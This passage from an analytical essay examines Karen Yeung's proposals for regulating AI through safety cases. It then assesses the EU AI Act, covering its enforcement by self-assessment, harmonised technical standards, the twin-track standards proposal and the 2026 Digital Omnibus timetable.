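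The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who advised the US inquiry into the Macondo blowout. Yeung and colleagues list several of her criticisms in a footnote, citing *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011), but do not answer them.

Her first concern is confirmation bias. People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to Hopkins, the safety case missed the hazards that caused the crash, and the Air Force had approved it internally without any outside challenge. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* recounts that the accident inquiry described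 a "culture of paper safety".

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore regime, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously for this reason. That answers the Nimrod example, but Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that reviewers share the bias of the people who write the cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that the case also examine why the system may be unsafe, which would partly remedy this bias. The police force would then have to look for the conditions in which its software fails.

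Leveson also doubts that regulators can find enough qualified people. She recalls a European regulator who admitted that his staff could not understand the details of the systems they certified, so they accepted the companies' probability estimates. When she asked how they could tell whether these were right, he had no answer. By her count, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. No country could employ one inspector for every AI system, so the proposal depends on separating a small number of high-risk systems from the rest. The authors insist on a properly resourced regulator but do not say who would pay for it.

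There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules. Wilkinson finds no support for Leveson's earlier claim that accident rates were much higher in some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil. Hopkins cites a 2006 study for the British regulator that found no direct evidence that a safety case regime for onshore plants had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any because such accidents are so rare. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, which is largely favourable.

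Some AI errors would be easier to study. If a camera system produces false alerts every day, a regulator with access to the logs could soon see whether the conditions it set reduce them. Other harms would stay hidden, such as people avoiding a demonstration because they expect cameras there.

### Turning rights into software

Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have much to learn, and suspect that software design can do only a limited amount to protect human rights, because these rights are abstract and their meaning changes over time. They want systems that give reasons and keep records so that people can challenge decisions, rather than systems that convert the law into code that makes violations impossible. This makes the proposal more realistic, but it leaves more work to regulators and courts.

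Their research agenda lists further obstacles. Engineers can formally verify some aircraft software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, but the authors say that the methods of 2019 could not do this for AI systems. They thought this was why nobody used AI where safety was critical. AI is now used in such settings. Yeung and Li describe tests of driverless cars on public roads without a human safety driver. Companies have therefore gone ahead without the proof, so the authors' demand for other kinds of evidence is more pressing.

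People also use software for purposes its designers never intended. The authors give the example of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool built for use after trial, which American courts came to use before trial in decisions such as bail. A licence for facial recognition would therefore have to specify the purpose rather than approve the software in general, so that a police force with permission to look for violent offenders could not quietly add protesters to the watchlist.

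The proposal also requires lawyers who understand software and engineers who understand human rights, and the authors concede that most universities train neither. They describe software development as still largely a "craft", in which programmers value the freedom to tinker, and warn that their regime is "unlikely to take root" unless that culture changes.

### The innovation objection

The authors expect critics to say that their regime would stifle innovation and kill start-ups. They reply that regulation can also encourage useful inventions, as when legal limits on emissions helped create a market for technology that reduces them. They admit that it was too early to tell whether the GDPR had reduced the number of new technology firms.

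The emissions example shows that a law can direct innovation towards a public goal, but not that the law costs start-ups nothing. The authors note that young firms often work with weak audit trails, so having to document everything would require a bigger change from them than from a large company with a legal department. They also quote Alessandro Mantelero, a data protection scholar, who accepts that such rules might raise costs and delay products at first, but expects more accurate systems and fewer complaints later.

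Experience offshore supports both sides. Wilkinson reports that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy, and quotes a review according to which one or two operations may have become uneconomic as a result. But he also argues that detailed rules could never have kept up with new technology and would have stifled innovation, including in safety. A regime that lets companies choose their methods avoids that problem, though they still have to pay for the proof. Yeung and colleagues would require less proof for low-risk systems, so the cost to a start-up would depend heavily on how the law defined low risk.

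## Her assessment of the EU AI Act and its technical standards, 2020–2026

The Commission's first plan for binding AI rules, the White Paper of February 2020, took up the expert group's seven requirements but applied them only to high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider would have to submit it to a conformity assessment, the kind of check that EU law already required for toys and radio equipment. According to Smuha and Yeung's 2025 chapter, the Commission largely overlooked the group's advice to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and ignored its call for precaution against "unacceptable" harm. The chapter cites Yeung's own 2020 response to the White Paper for the objection that a list of high-risk uses will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

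### Legally Trustworthy AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That August, members of the LEADS Lab, Yeung's research group at Birmingham, published a seven-author response, with Smuha listed first and Yeung last. They wrote that it was "high time" for binding rules. They welcomed the public enforcement, the outright bans on some practices, and the duties to log what high-risk systems do and register the systems in a European database.

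They then measured the bill against their own standard, "Legally Trustworthy AI", which requires AI regulation to secure the three pillars of a liberal democracy: fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. They concluded that the bill fell short on all three.

On fundamental rights, they called the bill "excessively technocratic". It required providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, as engineers do with the risk that a machine will injure someone. They wanted a test of necessity and proportionality instead, because rights have a special legal status. Suppose a company sells software that assesses benefit claims and wrongly refuses 2% of them. The company could weigh those refusals against the savings and call the risk acceptable under the bill, but the savings might not count as a justification at all under a rights test.

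The rule of law requires that people can enforce their rights. The authors thought the bill put "undue faith" in conformity assessment and in the CE mark, the label by which a producer declares that a product meets EU requirements. The bill gave people harmed by an AI system no way to complain and no right to redress. National authorities were to enforce the rules, but nothing guaranteed them the staff or money to do so.

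As for democracy, the public would have no say in later changes to the high-risk list, decisions about which risks were acceptable, or the technical standards that would fill in the details.

The authors admitted that the bill's legal basis, mainly the EU's power to regulate its single market, might not allow some of their amendments. They asked the Commission to put those into another law if necessary. The table compares five of their demands with the bill and with the Act adopted in 2024.

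| Demand in 2021 | Commission's bill, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Let affected people complain and seek redress | Neither | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain (Article 85), but the Act gives no right to compensation |
| Give people the information they need to contest a system | No meaningful right | Right to an explanation of decisions with serious effects, for most listed high-risk systems (Article 86) |
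| Test interference with rights for necessity and proportionality | Not consistently required | Public bodies and firms providing public services must assess the impact on rights before use (Article 27) |
| More independent checks before sale | Mostly self-assessment | Mostly self-assessment, except for certain biometric systems (Article 43) |
| Ban emotion recognition by police and other public bodies with coercive powers | No ban | Banned in workplaces and education only (Article 5) |

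The first three rows show real progress, but it is hard to say how much the response contributed, because many other groups were also lobbying for changes when the European Parliament pushed for remedies and impact assessments in 2023. The impact assessment may also be superficial. The Act provides for an automated tool so that organisations can complete it "in a simplified manner", and Smuha and Yeung expect this to encourage box-ticking.

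Legislators almost reversed the demand on emotion recognition. The authors were most worried about its use by officials who can arrest or detain people, but the ban protects employees and students. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists other emotion recognition as high-risk, so the police can use a system that meets the requirements for that category.

The Act is weaker than the bill in one respect. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can decide that the system poses no significant risk, and so avoid the high-risk requirements. The provider must justify this decision and register the system, and the authorities can challenge the decision. The Council, which represents national governments, proposed this exemption in 2022, and Parliament kept it.

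### Who checks a high-risk system

Smuha and Yeung's chapter contains Yeung's fullest assessment of the final Act. According to a footnote, Smuha mainly wrote the history and the account of the Act's contents, while Yeung mainly wrote the section on enforcement. That section draws on a lecture Yeung gave in Melbourne in September 2022, well before the Act was final. She could reuse the argument because, she and Smuha write, the flaws in the Commission's enforcement plan "remain unaltered".

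In outline, the Act requires a company to take these steps before it sells software that ranks job applicants. The company sets up a risk management system and identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It reduces them until it judges the remaining risks acceptable, then tests the software and documents the results. Finally, it assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the software in the EU database.

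After the sale, a national authority can investigate, demand documents and training data, and order the software off the market. According to Smuha and Yeung, however, it has no proactive role before then and acts only once it has grounds for suspicion. A rejected applicant's complaint could provide those grounds, but few applicants will know how the software ranked them or why.

Smuha and Yeung classify this as meta-regulation, which Yeung herself proposed in 2019, so she can hardly object to companies choosing their own methods. But her proposal required a company to convince a regulator, and to obtain a licence first for the most sensitive systems. The Act requires much of the documentation she wanted, but for most high-risk systems nobody outside the company has to read it before the system is used on people. The chapter quotes Hopkins as saying that a safety case without independent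 scrutiny "may not be worth the paper it is written on".

One of the chapter's two main pieces of evidence that self-assessment fails is a study by Larson and Jordan of toy recalls over two years. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. But recalls count only the dangerous toys that someone finds, so stricter market surveillance in Europe would also raise the number.

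The other is the scandal over breast implants that the French manufacturer PIP had filled with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German certifier had approved the company, but under the procedure PIP had chosen, the certifier audited its quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants. The case is good evidence against checking paperwork instead of products. It also raises a doubt about Yeung's own remedy, because PIP did have an independent assessor and was paying it.

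### Is this ethics washing again?

In 2019 Yeung and her co-authors objected that technology companies chose their own ethical standards and judged their own compliance. The Act only partly repeats that arrangement. A company must follow the Act, whereas the Guidelines were voluntary, and it cannot replace the EU Charter with principles it prefers. If its declaration of compliance is false, it has broken the law and may have to pay a substantial fine. Rivals that don't comply run the same risk, so the Act also weakens the competitive pressure that Yeung thought would defeat any voluntary code.

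The company has regained the freedom to settle conflicts between rights and its own interests. "Acceptable" risk is almost as open a term as "fairness" in a corporate code, and the company decides what it means unless an authority or a court later disagrees. In that sense the Act resembles a self-assessed tax return, which is mandatory but works only if people expect the tax office to check some of the returns. Smuha and Yeung read the Act as requiring an authority to have "sufficient reasons" to think a system presents a risk before it can evaluate it. If they are right, a company whose product is biased in ways that are hard to notice has little reason to fear enforcement.

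The chapter's conclusion therefore seems too harsh. Smuha and Yeung find it difficult to say that the Act offers much more than "motherhood and apple pie", the phrase Yeung had used in her Goethe-Institut interview for the expert group's statements. No number of inspectors could have made the Guidelines enforceable, but national authorities could enforce the Act if they had enough staff and used their powers.

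### Technical standards as a source of law

Most companies will not want to guess what "acceptable" means. They can instead follow harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standards are formally voluntary, but Smuha and Yeung expect them to become binding in practice and to determine how much protection people receive. Even for biometric systems that normally need an outside assessment, Article 43 lets a provider assess itself if it applies harmonised standards in full.

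The Commission gave the work to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards for everything from machinery to electrical equipment. Smuha and Yeung object that large companies tend to dominate standards committees because they can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Civil society groups may take part but rarely have the money or technical staff. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, and anyone who wants to read one has to buy it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, public regulators publish their guidance for free and usually invite comments on a draft.

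They also doubt that the committees can do the job, however well-intentioned their members. Most members are engineers and computer scientists who have never worked with human rights rulings. CENELEC's rules require a harmonised standard to contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". This works for chemicals, whose concentration a laboratory can measure. A standard for police facial recognition could set a maximum rate of false alerts, but no test method can establish whether the police should use the technology at a demonstration. That depends on who is demonstrating, why the police want to watch them and what else the police could do.

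This is the strongest part of the chapter, but it does not show that standards are useless. A standard requiring companies to measure error rates separately for men and women by a specified method would help a court decide whether hiring software discriminates. The danger is that the presumption of compliance could lead companies and courts to treat a good test result as proof that a system respects people's rights.

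### The twin-track proposal

In 2025 Yeung and Patricia Shaw, chief executive of Beyond Reach Consulting, suggested a way to take the most political questions away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes them as experts involved in drafting the AI standards, so they were criticising work they had taken part in.

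Yeung and Shaw propose two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart ETSI would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over standards where the interests of the people affected conflict with those of the provider, or where the need to protect them is politically disputed. It would issue these as common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself and which give companies the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards do. The Act already allows common specifications for high-risk systems, but only if no harmonised standard is forthcoming. Yeung and Shaw would make them the normal choice for contested matters, after an open public debate.

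A standard for the file format of an AI system's logs would go to CEN and CENELEC, while one on how to decide whether hiring software treats applicants fairly would go to the Commission. Many cases would be less clear. Software that prioritizes emergency calls, for example, raises questions of both safety and equal treatment, and someone would have to choose the track for its standard. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria and procedures need further work.

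Businesses and trade officials mostly want to keep the present system. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Common Specifications* (2025) that harmonised standards should remain the main tool because they promote innovation, legal certainty and competitiveness. It would limit common specifications to well-defined exceptional cases. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, accepts them only as a temporary fallback and fears that the Commission will create a parallel system. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) directs Yeung's complaint at common specifications instead, calling the procedure for adopting them "unclear and untransparent". It would rather the Commission spent the money on preparing standards.

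DIGITALEUROPE has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the history of the expert group supports its doubts. The Commission chose that group's members too, yet the "red lines" disappeared from the Guidelines, so putting the Commission in charge again would not guarantee a different result. The Commission does have the advantage of being a public institution answerable to the European Parliament, and people can read its rules for free.

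The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 chapter. If fundamental rights cannot be turned into general technical standards, as Smuha and Yeung suspect, the Commission will not be able to do it either. Yeung and Shaw partly avoid the problem by calling the second kind of standard "socio-technical". Such a standard could specify whom a company must consult and what it must justify, without having to measure a right.

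Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, also complained about secrecy, objecting that CEN and CENELEC published neither minutes nor a list of participants and bound the participants to confidentiality. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect.

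The organisation then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman praised the Commission's constructive engagement and said its reply had clarified how it monitors the work, but she was not fully satisfied. On 27 November she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission for improvements. This supports Yeung and Shaw's criticism of the procedure, but it does not show whether companies have used the procedure to weaken the standards, which is hard to investigate while so much of the drafting is confidential.

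### The omnibus and the new timetable

The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have also been slow. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed that deadline as well. Yeung saw the second delay as an opportunity for the Commission to step in with common specifications.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend the Act. It would have delayed the high-risk rules by tying their start to the availability of standards, so private bodies would have influenced both what the law required and when it began. In March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that set fixed dates instead, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

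The fixed dates remained after the negotiations with the Council. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, says that delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the Omnibus entered into force, six days before most of the Act began to apply.

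European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) sets out the new timetable. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, will follow on 2 August 2028. Because the dates are fixed, the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

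The omnibus also allows all small and medium-sized companies to meet the duty to have a quality management system in a simplified way, which only the smallest could do before. Providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules still have to register them, but with less information. The European Parliament and Council maintain that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection. They also added one ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

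Some lawyers think the changes did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. She considers the omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says it only gave Brussels more time. She and Yeung would probably agree that a postponement solves nothing, although they want opposite solutions.

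CEN and CENELEC have so far finished one harmonised standard for the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems. The Commission announced the standard's official publication on 19 October 2026, and the others were still in development that month. A good quality management system may well prevent careless mistakes, but the German certifier audited that kind of system at PIP. Yeung's main concern is how a company should decide which risks to people's rights are acceptable, and that needs a different kind of standard.

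Smuha and Yeung had expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness at the end of 2026. Most of their criticism concerns the high-risk rules, and there can be no evidence of how well those work before December 2027.
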